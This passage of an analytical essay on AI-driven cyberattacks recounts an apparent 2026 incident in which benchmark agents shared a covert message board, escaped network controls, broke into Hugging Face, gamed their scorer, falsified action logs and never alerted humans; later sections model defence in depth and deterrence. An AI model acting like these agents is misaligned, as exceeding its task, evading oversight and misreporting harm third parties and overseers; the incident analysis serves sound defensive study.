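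As late as November, officials had not seen exploitation rise in step with the number of flaws that software makers were finding and fixing. Attackers may be slow to adopt the new methods, or a lack of skill may never have held most of them back, as Hutchins argues.

In autumn 2026, researchers at the security startup Cathedral said that their AI agents had got into Anthropic's business systems through another company's software in under 12 hours, and had reached salary records and internal messages (eSecurity Planet, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems*, 2026). Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no model weights, source code or conversations. It also said that Cathedral had overstated the risk and broken the rules of Anthropic's reward programme for reporting flaws, while Cathedral said that it had followed research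 standards. Even by Anthropic's account, the agents gained some access to a company with far more security expertise than most.

In late October, thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026) reports that the FBI blamed North Korea. Futurism reported in November 2026 that Binance's own investigation described months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool. The security executive Ori Segal argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026) that this tool, one of Binance's own, was the only novelty and the other steps needed no AI.

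The Binance theft shows that one of the largest attacks on record could still depend on slow, patient deception by people. But a target worth billions was always going to attract skilled attackers willing to work on it for months. The shortage of experts mainly protected organisations with too little to steal to justify months of work, and the theft is weak evidence of how safe they are now.

### Scarce skill for defenders

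Most organisations could never afford to have an expert attack their systems regularly, and AI makes that much cheaper too. The clearest example so far is Mozilla, which made 271 fixes to Firefox for flaws it found with Mythos Preview. Fixing a flaw removes it for every attacker, however many copies of a model they run, and Firefox can install most updates with little effort from users.

Defenders may not need the best model either. The AI Security Institute tried several models on a test copy of its own systems, and all of them found weaknesses worth fixing. A small company's staff could do the same, but they would have to check the findings, which could take a while, judging by ARTEMIS's false reports.

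However, defenders have less freedom in how they use AI. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) reports a warning from Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, that this imbalance will probably lead to more attacks while automated defences struggle to keep up. Part of the reason is that a careless scan can knock out a service people depend on. In the university trial, one of the researchers therefore watched the agents at all times, ready to stop them, while somebody in the university's IT department monitored the network. A criminal who runs the same agents against the same network can leave them unattended.

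## Attackers that do not tire: the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

In early July 2026 OpenAI started tens of thousands of AI agents on a hacking test and left them to work, many for days. About 700 of them took part in a break-in at Hugging Face that nobody had asked for. The investigations published by Hugging Face, OpenAI and METR are together the best evidence so far of how an attack goes when the attackers do not get tired, bored or discouraged.

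### From a security test to a break-in

The agents were taking ExploitGym, the exploit-writing test described earlier. OpenAI wanted to measure its models' full abilities, so it switched off safeguards that are in the versions its customers use. According to METR, about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

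OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, without direct access to the Internet. But the agents all fetched software from the same internal store, and on 8 July some of them discovered they could leave each other messages there. About 1,200 agents joined the resulting message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. Previously unknown flaws in the store also let them reach the Internet.

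Hugging Face later recovered records of about 17,600 of the agents' actions. The daily counts below are from noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

| Date | Recovered actions | Main events |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | Agents take over an unsecured program on an outside server and use it as a base |
| 10 July | 1,135 | An agent finds 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset |
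| 11 July | 7,677 | Agents get into Hugging Face's production systems |
| 12 July | 3,892 | Agents spread to more systems, but most of those on the board stop running |
| 13 July | 1,130 | Agents copy private source code, and Hugging Face cuts off their access |

The campaign lasted about four and a half days, and the agents spent roughly the last two and a half inside Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI found that the agents ran their own code on 41 production workers, the programs that process users' datasets. They went from controlling one worker to having administrator access to several groups of machines in under 13 hours. They also downloaded four private collections of source code. According to Hugging Face, the only customer content they opened was five datasets that appeared to be connected with the test.

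### What the agents were looking for

Many agents had tasks that were accidentally impossible. According to OpenAI, tasks that no model had ever solved made up 22% of ExploitGym but 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. METR cites a higher estimate from ExploitGym's creators, who think 30–40% of the target programs cannot be exploited through the assigned flaw. The 22% and 30–40% figures may both be right, because OpenAI's scorer did not check which flaw an agent had used and so would have accepted solutions that used a different one.

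To pass a task, an agent had to submit a secret code that it was supposed to get by breaking in. Within hours of starting the message board, agents had worked out how to calculate the codes without breaking in. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the code. It did not, and METR believes they could have passed by submitting the codes they had calculated. A person who was fed up would probably have tried that and stopped. The agents spent the next few days looking for a way to fool the check they expected, which led them to Hugging Face.

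The investigators disagree about what the agents were looking for. Hugging Face concluded that they wanted to steal the test's solutions, according to the timeline that Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. OpenAI also describes them as looking for solutions, but METR thinks they were more interested in how the scorer worked. METR used AI to classify the reasons that 100 agents had written down for joining the attack. It found that about 60% mainly wanted information about the scorer, and about 30% mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts.

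METR did not check these classifications in detail and says the two motives were often hard to separate. Its account is still probably more accurate than Hugging Face's, because METR could read the agents' reasoning, while Hugging Face had to infer the motive from their actions.

The agents had little reason to expect success. METR found that they often had no clear idea how attacking Hugging Face would help them. The agent that first ran code on Hugging Face's servers knew that another agent had searched one relevant collection and found nothing. It reasoned that other records might still contain something useful, and that it had a large computing budget left.

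Under the attack condition, attackers stop when the expected gain no longer covers the cost. OpenAI was paying for these agents' computing, so they had no such reason to stop. A company with nothing worth stealing therefore cannot assume that agents like these will leave it alone. But a criminal who had to pay for the computing might give up much sooner. OpenAI's report does not include the cost of the runs, so the case is poor evidence of how long a profit-seeking attacker would continue.

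### Limits that a human team would have had

Most of the 17,600 actions achieved nothing. Extracts from Hugging Face's report, quoted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, describe agents that switched to another route when one was blocked and kept returning to earlier leads. Each time their temporary workspaces disappeared, they rebuilt their tools and continued. Hugging Face says that a capable person could have found and exploited the same flaws. But the agents averaged one recovered action every 22 seconds, day and night, for four and a half days. SC Media's *Why human speed defense has failed* points out that a human attacker has to decide how much time a target is worth, because every failed attempt takes time.

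An AI attacker can still give up if nobody has trained it to persist or paid for it to continue. In the university trial described earlier, several agents stopped early or got stuck. OpenAI had trained the main model in the Hugging Face intrusion to persist, and it allowed some agents far more computing than its customers can buy. Agents that could work for longer were more likely to join the message board.

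Human groups also lose knowledge when a skilled member leaves, and the message board largely prevented this. About ten hours after one agent started the board, another arrived with the same task and a much larger computing budget. The first agent sent the newcomer a file of its findings, and the newcomer then directed hundreds of other agents.

The agents shared discoveries just as easily. Early on 11 July, an agent found a way to make a Hugging Face server disclose private files. Another agent confirmed that it worked and reported this on the board. The share of the board's agents taking part in the attack then rose rapidly from about 20% to over 90%. On 19 July, after the attack had ended, agents running on a different model found keys that earlier agents had left in OpenAI's systems and used them to regain administrator access there.

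People who work together on a crime usually protect their own freedom and share of the money. An agent's nearest equivalent was passing its own task, but some agents risked failing theirs to get information for the group. They tried things that could crash their own run or destroy the program they were supposed to attack. Leading agents had others recruit volunteers that had little computing budget left, and the recruiters pressured those that hesitated. One volunteer announced a risky experiment and then sent no more messages. The others concluded that the damage was permanent and warned everyone not to repeat the experiment.

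Some of this was less selfless than it sounds, because several volunteers thought they had already ruined their chances of passing. One reasoned that its prospects were "maybe already near zero". Another agent cancelled its experiment minutes before submitting its work because it thought the risk of failing was too high. But an attacker can always start more agents with nothing to lose. Human attackers rarely let themselves be caught so that their accomplices can learn how a defence works, whereas someone running a thousand agents can easily sacrifice a few to find out.

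A secret shared by 700 people would also probably leak. METR found that agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, but seldom held back because of it. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR searched about 1,300 transcripts and found between three and six agents that had considered alerting a human, but none did so. Some agents also tried to falsify records of their actions, mainly to deceive the automatic scorer.

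The agents showed some restraint. One agent vetoed another's proposal to email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, quotes a Hugging Face employee who found that the agents only simulated destructive commands to the company's cloud systems. A criminal could instruct agents to be less careful.

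The agents worked together inefficiently, and they got as far as they did partly because they could keep going despite wasting most of their effort. They undid each other's work, argued about who was in charge of what, and made confident predictions that were wrong. METR could not tell how much their collaboration helped and how much it distracted them. By 13 July they still had not found the general method of cheating they wanted.

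### What failed and what held

Shared and exposed credentials were one of the main weaknesses. OpenAI had given many agents the same credential for the software store, and in June the agents combined it with an unknown flaw to gain administrator access to the store. The 14 credentials that an agent found in July belonged to Hugging Face users and were publicly accessible. Once inside, the agents benefited from what Hugging Face describes as familiar weaknesses, including long-lived credentials that gave too much access.

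Unknown flaws also let the agents get round defences that were otherwise working. OpenAI's network controls blocked one agent's direct attempt to reach the Internet, but the agent then got through using the software store. OpenAI needed the store to fetch packages from outside, so a flaw in it gave the agent access that the controls were meant to prevent.

Some permission checks held. One GPT-5.6 agent took over a Hugging Face worker and obtained its temporary credential. The credential let it read information about that worker and the machine it ran on, but the system refused its requests for broader information and stored secrets. More patience would not have helped that agent. But other agents, with different access, did reach stored secrets. A missing permission is a hard barrier only for the account that lacks it, and several hundred agents sharing what they find may hold many accounts.

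Other defences held too, including Hugging Face's bot check on new accounts. The agents took control of a program that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing company, and used it as their base. According to Modal, they did not get past the isolation around the program.

Hugging Face finally shut the agents out on 13 July by revoking credentials and having Modal close their base. One agent posted on the message board that its credential no longer worked. Another thought the service was overloaded and decided to wait for it to recover, but a revoked credential does not start working again, however long an agent waits.

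Revocation ended the attack, but a large share of the agents had already stopped running, all at the same moment, at about 01:30 UTC on 12 July. They included all 11 that METR's analysis identified as the main coordinators. METR does not know why they stopped, but suspects that something outside the agents shut them down. Without that luck, Hugging Face would have had to deal with many more agents for another day and a half.

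### The alert on 27 June

OpenAI could have stopped the agents before they reached Hugging Face. The agents had been leaving notes for each other in the software store since May. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged scanning of OpenAI's research network. Staff traced this to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using the store both as a message board and as a route to other systems, but the staff on call judged that they did not need to stop the run.

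On 4 July the agents' heavy use made the store crash. The next day, investigators found that someone had gained administrator access to it. OpenAI rebuilt the store, blocked the flaw that had allowed this and removed the shared credential from new runs. But it resumed hacking tests on 7 July, and a day later the agents had a new message board. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for handling incidents had not understood how significant the agents' communication was.

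Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI began to suspect its own agents only after another internal alert on 19 July. OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. As Willison recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), Hugging Face had already revoked them, which is how OpenAI learned it was responsible.

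OpenAI says its new system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. But the alert on 27 June gave staff two weeks, and they let the run continue. A new rule may matter more. Staff who receive one of the most serious alerts have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and if they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The agents kept running in June because nobody was sure they were dangerous, and under the new rule that uncertainty should lead staff to pause them.

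### Wearing out the defenders

Defenders do get tired, and this case fits Irregular's fear that they would have too many alerts to examine. Hugging Face says the successful route was hidden among the failures. At a minute each, one person would have needed 293 hours, or more than seven working weeks, to read all 17,600 recovered actions.

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company was already using a language model to sort security alerts, and it noticed the intrusion by connecting several of them. It then used AI agents to reconstruct the attack in hours instead of days. Forlini reports that the company first tried Anthropic's models, but their safeguards blocked much of the work, so it switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model.

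The agents spread through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend. The company has since improved its alarms so that a serious alert reaches someone within minutes on any day.

Companies that rely on people to read alerts have a harder time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a team can investigate 100 alerts a day and normally receives 100, so it investigates them all. If an attacker's failed attempts raise the total to 1,000 and the team chooses at random, it has only a 10% chance of investigating the alert that matters. Real teams investigate the most serious alerts first, but that helps only if the important one looks serious. At Hugging Face, the individual events were weak signals that meant little until someone put them together.

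AI can read all the transcripts of an attack, but someone still has to check its conclusions. METR had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts, even though it was one of the two models in the attack. In six days METR used about $400,000 worth of computing, and the model produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, more than the researchers could check properly. The model overlooked a large amount of data at one point and invented differences between two datasets at another, and METR didn't notice either mistake for some time. METR also could not rule out that the model had deliberately misled the researchers.

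Attackers can wear down ordinary employees too. Many companies ask staff to approve each login by tapping a prompt on their phone. Someone who has stolen a password can keep triggering prompts until the employee approves one, by mistake or to make the prompts stop. Uber said an intruder got into its systems in 2022 after a contractor received repeated prompts and eventually accepted one.

If an employee wrongly approved 1% of prompts, and each decision were independent, 100 prompts would have a 63% chance of getting at least one approval. A program can send prompts at three in the morning for weeks, to every employee whose password has leaked. A company can prevent most of this by limiting the number of prompts, or by making the employee type in a number shown on the login screen. An employee who isn't logging in can't see the number, so they can't approve the prompt just by tapping a button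 in irritation. The attacker would have to persuade them to enter the number, for example by phoning and pretending to be from the IT department.

Software maintainers receive large numbers of reports about possible flaws. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) describes the case of cURL, a program for transferring data that billions of devices use. Its maintainers used to pay people who reported security flaws, and about 15% of the reports were valid. In 2025 AI-written reports pushed the total to a record and the valid share fell to 5%, so the maintainers had to read about 20 reports to find one real flaw, up from about seven. They tried filtering out AI-written text and favouring people with a good reputation, but neither worked well, and in early 2026 they stopped paying rewards.

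The quality of the reports has since improved, but the maintainers now spend several hours a day on good ones. Better AI does not necessarily reduce their work, because real flaws have to be fixed, while false reports only have to be read and rejected. Firefox had 423 security fixes in April 2026, compared with an average of 21.5 a month in 2025.

Happe and colleagues warn that attackers could exploit exhausted maintainers by sending them a fix that secretly contains a new flaw. They cite research that found such an attack costs about a thousandth as much as defending against it. Automatic checks caught only about 62% of the attacks, so tired maintainers would have to catch the rest.

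## Many attempts against many layers of defence

Most of the agents' 17,600 recovered actions at Hugging Face achieved nothing, yet the attack succeeded. Lohn uses three models to work out how many layers of defence a system needs against attackers who can fail that often. His optimism about layers assumes that they fail independently. In all three models, the protection can disappear if one of the numbers is slightly worse than the defender expected.

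### Why a million copies of a worm can all fail

Suppose a worm relies on one flaw, which 10% of computers have. Sending ten copies to the same computer is no better than sending one, because either the flaw is there and the first copy gets in, or it isn't and they all fail. But if an attacker tries ten different tricks, each with an independent 10% chance of working, the chance of getting in rises to about 65%.

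Every copy of a worm exploits the same flaw, so one fix stops them all. Healey (2026), in *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past*, recalls that when the SQL Slammer worm struck in January 2003, the investment bank where he worked disconnected from the Internet for a week while staff fixed the flaw. After that, the number of copies still circulating made no difference to the bank.

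Huge numbers of attempts are nothing new, as Hutchins points out on MalwareTech. What AI could add is variety.

### Layers that block

Lohn's simplest model covers layers that either stop an attempt or fail to. Suppose each layer has a chance *p* of failing. If the layers fail independently, an attempt gets past two of them with chance *p*², and past *n* of them with chance *p*^*n*. The attempt therefore fails with chance 1 − *p*^*n*, and *N* independent attempts all fail with chance (1 − *p*^*n*)^*N*. The chance that at least one succeeds is

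*L* = 1 − (1 − *p*^*n*)^*N*

When this chance is small, it is roughly *N* × *p*^*n*. Ten times as many attempts make a breach about ten times as likely, but adding one layer that fails 10% of the time cancels out the increase.

Lohn's main example uses very weak layers, each of which fails about 43% of the time. The table shows how many of these layers it would take to keep the chance of a breach to 0.1%, and how many stronger ones.

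| Independent attempts | Layers that fail 43% of the time | Layers that fail 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 4 |
| 1 million | 25 | 9 |
| 1 trillion | 41 | 15 |

A defender could also keep the original ten layers and improve them. Against a million attempts, each layer would have to fail no more than about 13% of the time.

By the same arithmetic, a breach becomes much more likely if AI gets better at beating each layer. If a company has 25 layers and faces a million attempts, raising each layer's failure rate from 43% to 60% raises the chance of a breach from under 0.1% to about 94%. Better attackers may therefore be a greater danger than more numerous ones. In ExploitGym, standard defences stopped 94% of GPT-5.4's exploits but only 71% of Mythos Preview's. Against three independent layers like that, Mythos Preview would get through more than 100 times as often as GPT-5.4.

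The layers also have to be in series, as the Cloud Security Alliance recommends, so that an attacker must beat all of them. Two layers that each fail 10% of the time let through 1% of attempts if one is behind the other. If they guard two separate entrances, an attacker who tries both gets in 19% of the time.

### Layers that delay

In Lohn's delay model, layers only slow intruders down until defenders notice and remove them. An intruder takes a time τ to get through each layer, and defenders notice intruders at an average rate λ, such as twice an hour. The chance of getting through one layer unnoticed is e^(−λτ), so the chance of getting through *n* layers unnoticed is e^(−λτ*n*), which replaces *p*^*n* in the formula for blocking.

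Each attempt's chance of success depends on the product λτ. If AI makes both sides ten times faster, λ is ten times higher and τ is a tenth as long, so the chance stays the same. Attackers can make ten times as many attempts in a year, but if the two sides are equally fast, two or three extra layers make up for that.

The problem is far more serious if only the attackers get faster. The table shows how many layers are needed to keep the chance of a breach to 0.1% against a million attempts.

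| Time an intruder needs for each layer, compared with the defenders' average time to notice | Layers needed |
|---|---|
| Twice as long | 11 |
| The same | 21 |
| Half as long | 42 |
| A tenth as long | 208 |

Suppose a network has five layers, and defenders take 30 minutes on average to notice and remove an intruder. An intruder who needs 29 minutes for each layer, the average in CrowdStrike's figures for how fast intruders move, has a 0.8% chance of getting through all five. One who needs 27 seconds for each, the fastest time in those figures, has a 93% chance.

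Lohn points out that attackers often move slowly to avoid setting off alerts. A fast AI attacker spends less time at each layer but may be easier to notice while it is there, which would cancel out some of the advantage of speed.

### Attackers that learn

Attackers in the models above learn nothing from their failures. In Lohn's third model, an attacker can work on one layer until it breaks and then move to the next, while the broken layer stays open to that attacker. If each try has a chance *p* of breaking the layer, the attacker fails (1 − *p*)/*p* times on average before succeeding. With *p* at 5%, that is 19 failures per layer, or 285 for 15 layers. An attacker who had to beat all 15 layers in a single attempt would need about 3 × 10^19 attempts on average.

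The defender's main protection is that each failed attempt is a chance to notice the attacker. If the detection rate is 5%, the chance of going unnoticed 285 times in a row is 0.95^285, or about one in 2.2 million. Lohn calculates that 100,000 such attackers would have less than a 5% chance of causing even one breach. If the detection rate were halved to 2.5%, about 70 of them would succeed, by the same calculation.

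The calculation also understates the danger, because it treats every attacker as having average luck. Some break each layer sooner than average, which makes them the most likely to escape notice. If a try is as likely to be noticed as to break the layer, an attacker has a roughly even chance of getting through each layer unnoticed. The chance of getting through all 15 is then about one in 32,768, so about three of the 100,000 attackers would succeed.

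| Detection rate | Attackers expected to get through, by Lohn's method | Attackers expected to get through, allowing for luck |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.00000001 | 0.007 |
| 5% | 0.04 | 3 |
| 2.5% | 70 | 230 |

Lohn's broader conclusion still holds after this correction, because the defender can compensate by adding layers. Bringing the chance of a breach below 5% would take 21 layers at a detection rate of 5%, and 36 layers at 2.5%. But doubling the detection rate helps much less than Lohn suggests, and 15 layers are not enough in his example.

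The model also assumes that defenders repair every broken layer once they discover an attacker, so that anyone who comes back has to start again. But repairs can be slow. The Cloud Security Alliance says that changing a single firewall rule can take weeks or months in organisations with complex networks. An AI attacker that returns the same day may find the layers still broken.

Lohn leaves out sharing between attackers, on the grounds that they would worry about defenders listening in. This is reasonable for rival criminals, but one person running thousands of agents can let them share everything, as the agents at Hugging Face did on their message board. Lohn's *Defense in Depth* (2019) has a formula that suits this case better, because it counts every layer that any attacker has broken. The number of layers has to exceed

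number of attackers × time to find and repair a broken layer ÷ time to break a layer

If an attacker breaks one layer a day and defenders take ten days to find and repair each break, the defenders need more than ten layers against one attacker and more than 1,000 against a hundred. Lohn compares this to whack-a-mole and considers it hopeless for organisations with many attackers.

On the other hand, his 2026 model leaves out a benefit of repairs. When a company fixes a flaw or changes a stolen password because of one attacker, it also shuts out every other attacker who was relying on that flaw or password.

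### How much AI attempts vary

Lohn's figures for large numbers of attempts assume that the attempts are independent. AI agents do vary their approach. Erdem (2026), in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, had four older models attack the same deliberately weak server 100 times each. GPT-4o-mini used 98 different strategies in its 100 runs, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite used 48. But GPT-4o-mini succeeded less often, completing the attack in 56 runs compared with Gemini's 85. The server had only three deliberate weaknesses, and if its owner had fixed them, nearly all these strategies would probably have failed together.

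A better test of independence is whether a model that fails at a task succeeds when it tries again. *MobileCybench* (2026) gave AI agents two tries at attacking mobile apps under various conditions. In 47 set-ups the agents produced a working exploit on both tries, and in another 30 they produced one on only a single try. So a second try helped, but an agent that had succeeded once usually succeeded again.

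The same pattern is stronger in repair work. In *CWE-bench*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues (2026) gave models four tries at each of 250 tasks that involved finding and fixing security flaws. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 64% of its tries. If each try had had an independent 64% chance of success, it would have failed all four tries on only about four tasks. It failed all four on 68 tasks and succeeded on all four on another 138, so it could do most tasks either almost always or almost never.

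If attacks are similar, the millionth attempt by one model against one target adds much less than Lohn's formula implies. An attacker can get more variety by using several models. In *CWE-bench*, Claude Opus 5.5 fixed 33 tasks that GPT-6 Astra never fixed, and the three leading models together fixed 226, compared with 198 for the best one alone. But even four models that fail for different reasons provide much less variety than a million independent attackers would.

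Maschmeyer (2025), in *Deception and Detection*, doubts that AI can supply the originality. He argues that attacks require creative deception, which AI models struggle with, and that defenders gain more from automation because models are good at recognising patterns. More recent results count against the first part of this argument. The models that beat Zero Energy found ways in that its builders had not intended, although there were no defenders to deceive.

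### When one flaw opens every layer

Layers are less useful if an attacker who beats one is more likely to beat the next. In *Defense in Depth*, Lohn represents this by multiplying each later layer's failure rate by a factor *f*. If layers normally fail 43% of the time and *f* is 1.5, each later layer fails 64.5% of the time once the earlier ones have failed. Holding off a million attempts then takes about 47 layers instead of 25. Adding layers still works, but the extra layers make it expensive.

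It stops working if a single flaw can open every layer. Suppose one attempt in 10,000 finds such a flaw. However strong the layers are otherwise, the chance that at least one of 100,000 attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^100,000 ≈ 99.995%

Adding layers doesn't help, because the same flaw lets the attacker through those too. To bring the chance of a breach down to 0.1%, the defender would have to cut the chance of finding the flaw to one in 100 million per attempt.

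One flaw of this kind is an administrator's password that can switch off all of a company's security products. Another is a trusted system that every other control has to let through, such as the software store that OpenAI's network controls had to allow in July 2026. Engineers have long allowed for such common causes when estimating how often machines and their backups fail together. *Correlated Failures in Hybrid Post-Quantum and Quantum Key Distribution* (2026) models two layers of encryption in a similar way, with some failures independent and others affecting both layers at once.

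### How real layers fail

Real security products tend to miss the same attacks. *Correlation of Detection Failures* (Frei, 2013) analysed tests of 37 products from 24 companies, including firewalls and antivirus software. If two products fail independently, multiplying their failure rates gives the share of attacks that both will miss. Of the 606 pairs compared, 91% failed together more often than this, by a factor of 6.1 on average.

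One of the tests ran 1,711 known exploits against each of nine firewalls, which missed about 4% of them on average. If two firewalls with that failure rate failed independently, about three exploits would get past both. But all nine firewalls missed the same eight exploits, so an attacker with any one of those could have got past all nine in a row. Frei's explanation is that most security companies get their information about new threats from the same sources.

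Adding a second product still helped, as single firewalls and intrusion-prevention systems missed 5.8% of exploits on average, while pairs missed 0.8%. However, the products are now over 13 years old, and the tests did not include zero-days, which no company's threat information would have covered. Products that recognise only known attacks would probably all miss a new one, but those that look for suspicious behaviour might catch it.

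Combining different kinds of defence seems to work better than adding more of the same kind. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested checks meant to stop AI agents from taking dangerous actions. Two AI models that each missed about 10% of dangerous actions would together have missed about 1% if their errors were independent, but they missed 5%. By a stricter count, any two AI models were equivalent to only 1.2 to 1.4 independent layers, while one AI model and a fixed set of rules were equivalent to about two. The test did not include an attacker trying to exploit the checks' shared weaknesses, and Yang warns that such an attacker could do much better.

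### What extra layers cost

Every layer that can block an attack can also block legitimate work, and these mistakes add up. If each layer wrongly interrupts 1% of employees' legitimate actions, and the mistakes are independent, ten layers interrupt nearly 10% and 25 layers interrupt 22%. Somebody who takes 50 actions a day that each pass through all 25 layers would be interrupted about 11 times. The independence that makes layers effective against attackers also makes them more irritating, because different layers interrupt different people.

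Lohn's 2026 paper gives no figures for the cost of extra layers, but his 2019 paper includes the price of buying defences. It assumes that a layer's price is roughly inversely proportional to its failure rate, so halving the failure rate doubles the price. On that assumption, the cheapest way to reach any given level of safety is to buy many mediocre layers, each failing about 37% of the time. But this leaves out the time each layer takes from the people who have to work with it. The more that time matters, the better it is to have a few strong layers, such as security keys and permissions granted only for good reason.

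Alerts also take up the security team's limited time. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) includes this limit in a model of layered detection, though it too assumes that the layers are independent. Once analysts have as many alerts as they can review, another alert may only delay their response to the others. In the delay model, this lowers λ, so an extra layer could leave the company worse off.

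AI could review the alerts, as Lohn hopes, but if the same model reviews them for every layer, an attack it mistakes for normal activity will get past all the layers. Using models from different companies may help only a little. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. The more accurate the models were, the more often their mistakes matched.

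## Punishment, reputation and finding out who did it

An alarm that comes too late to stop an attack can still help identify the attacker. If the attacker then faces prison, a large fine or a ruined career, other people may decide not to try. This is deterrence by punishment, and it depends on attribution, which means establishing who is responsible. Deterrence by punishment raises *q* and *F* in the attack condition, but doesn't make the system harder to break into.

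### What makes a threat work

In the economist Gary Becker's model, set out in *Crime and Punishment: An Economic Approach* (1968), people choose to offend if they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time, after allowing for the chance and size of the punishment. In theory, a 10% chance of losing $1,000 deters as well as a 0.1% chance of losing $100,000, since both cost the offender $100 on average. Governments may prefer the second, because it is cheaper to punish a few people harshly than to catch many. But Becker noted that people with experience of the courts thought offenders responded more to the chance of punishment than to its size.

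The criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded in a review, *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), that the certainty of being caught deters people more than the severity of the sentence. He found little evidence that lengthening already long prison sentences prevents much crime. Most of the studies concern street crime, where the sight of a police officer reminds people of the risk, but a hacker at home doesn't get that reminder.

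*Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (2017), by the political scientist Joseph Nye, describes four ways to discourage attacks. Defenders can punish attackers or make their attacks fail, which Nye called denial. Some attackers also hold back because they depend on the same banks and trade as their victims, or because an attack would damage their reputation. Denial works regardless of what the attacker wants or feels, but the other three require an attacker with something to lose.

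### How rarely hackers paid

Even before AI, few cybercrimes led to action against the offender. In *To Catch a Hacker* (2018), the American think tank Third Way estimated that the authorities took action against offenders in about 0.3% of reported cybercrimes. The figure might be nearer 0.05% if unreported crimes are included. But these are rates per crime, and a single arrest can stop somebody who has committed thousands. If each crime carried an independent 0.05% risk of being caught, somebody who committed 1,000 would have a 39% chance of being caught at least once.

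Many offenders also live where the police looking for them have no power. Russia's constitution forbids extraditing Russian citizens. The US government accused Evgeniy Bogachev, a Russian, of running a network that stole over $100 million, mostly from bank accounts. In 2015 it offered $3 million for information leading to his arrest, but he was still free ten years later.

Prosecutors sometimes charge people they will probably never put on trial, partly to embarrass the government behind them. The results have been mixed. The security company FireEye saw break-ins by Chinese groups decline from mid-2014, soon after the United States charged five Chinese military officers with hacking. It thought several things had contributed, including China's reorganisation of its armed forces. The United States charged officers of a Russian military intelligence unit in July 2018, but later accused the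 same unit of an attack on thousands of Georgian websites in October 2019.

Warnings seem to work better on amateurs. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) studied services that knock a website or an online gamer offline for a few dollars. Britain's National Crime Agency bought search adverts warning people who looked for these services that using them was illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped increasing during the campaign, while attacks on American targets kept rising. Police also shut down many of the services at once in December 2018, which reduced attacks for about ten weeks. The customers were often teenagers who lived within reach of the police and may not have known they were breaking the law.

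### When punishment is most of the cost

Weak law enforcement mattered less for most ordinary targets when attacks took a lot of work. In the example that introduced the attack condition, an attempt that brings in $50 on average became profitable once its cost fell from $200 to $2, leaving only punishment to deter the attacker. A 0.1% chance of losing $100,000 would add $100 to the expected cost, turning the average gain of $48 into a loss of $52. Punishment would then make up 98% of the attacker's expected cost, up from a third when each attempt cost $200.

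The result in this example depends heavily on the chance of being caught. At Third Way's lower estimate of 0.05%, the attacker loses only $2 per attempt. If a safe haven cuts the chance to a tenth of that, the attacker makes $43 per attempt.

Fast attacks also weaken deterrence, because a court can punish a person only so much. Suppose an attacker makes 10,000 attempts in one night, before any investigation has begun, and they bring in $500,000 and cost $20,000. Even if the attacker is then certain to lose $100,000, they still make a profit of $380,000. If the same attacks took years, an early arrest would probably prevent most of them.

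Recovering the money helps more in this case than a longer prison sentence. In June 2021 the US Department of Justice seized 63.7 of the 75 bitcoin that Colonial Pipeline, a fuel company, had paid to a ransomware gang. The seizure required no arrests, and it reduced the gang's gain (*G*) rather than increasing the punishment (*F*).

### People who attack with AI

Somebody who uses AI to commit a crime has as much to lose as any other criminal. In October 2024 a Tokyo court gave a 25-year-old man a suspended three-year prison sentence for creating malicious software with the help of generative AI.

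AI could make such people harder to catch. One person with a thousand agents has no accomplices, whereas gang members quarrel, talk and sometimes give evidence against each other. Investigators may also learn less from an attacker's working hours, language mistakes and favourite tools if a model does the work at all hours and writes in any language.

Using a model on an AI company's servers leaves records there. Anthropic used such records to investigate the suspected Chinese group that had used Claude in its attacks. A criminal can avoid leaving them by running an open-weight model privately, but still has to rent machines and collect the money, and AI does little to hide either.

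The new attackers may also be easier to deter than the old ones. AI might let an office worker in Manchester do what used to require a Russian gang, but the office worker has a job, a home and police nearby. The British adverts suggest that some people like this would stop if they knew they were likely to be caught. Enforcement could matter more against them than it did against professionals, if the police have enough investigators to handle many more suspects.

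### Tracing an attack back to its source

Attribution is a matter of degree, as Nye points out, and proof that satisfies an intelligence agency may not satisfy a court or the public. Attribution also takes time. When Hugging Face announced the July intrusion, it knew that AI agents had carried out the attack from start to finish, but according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach*, it had not publicly said who was responsible or what kind of model the attacker had used.

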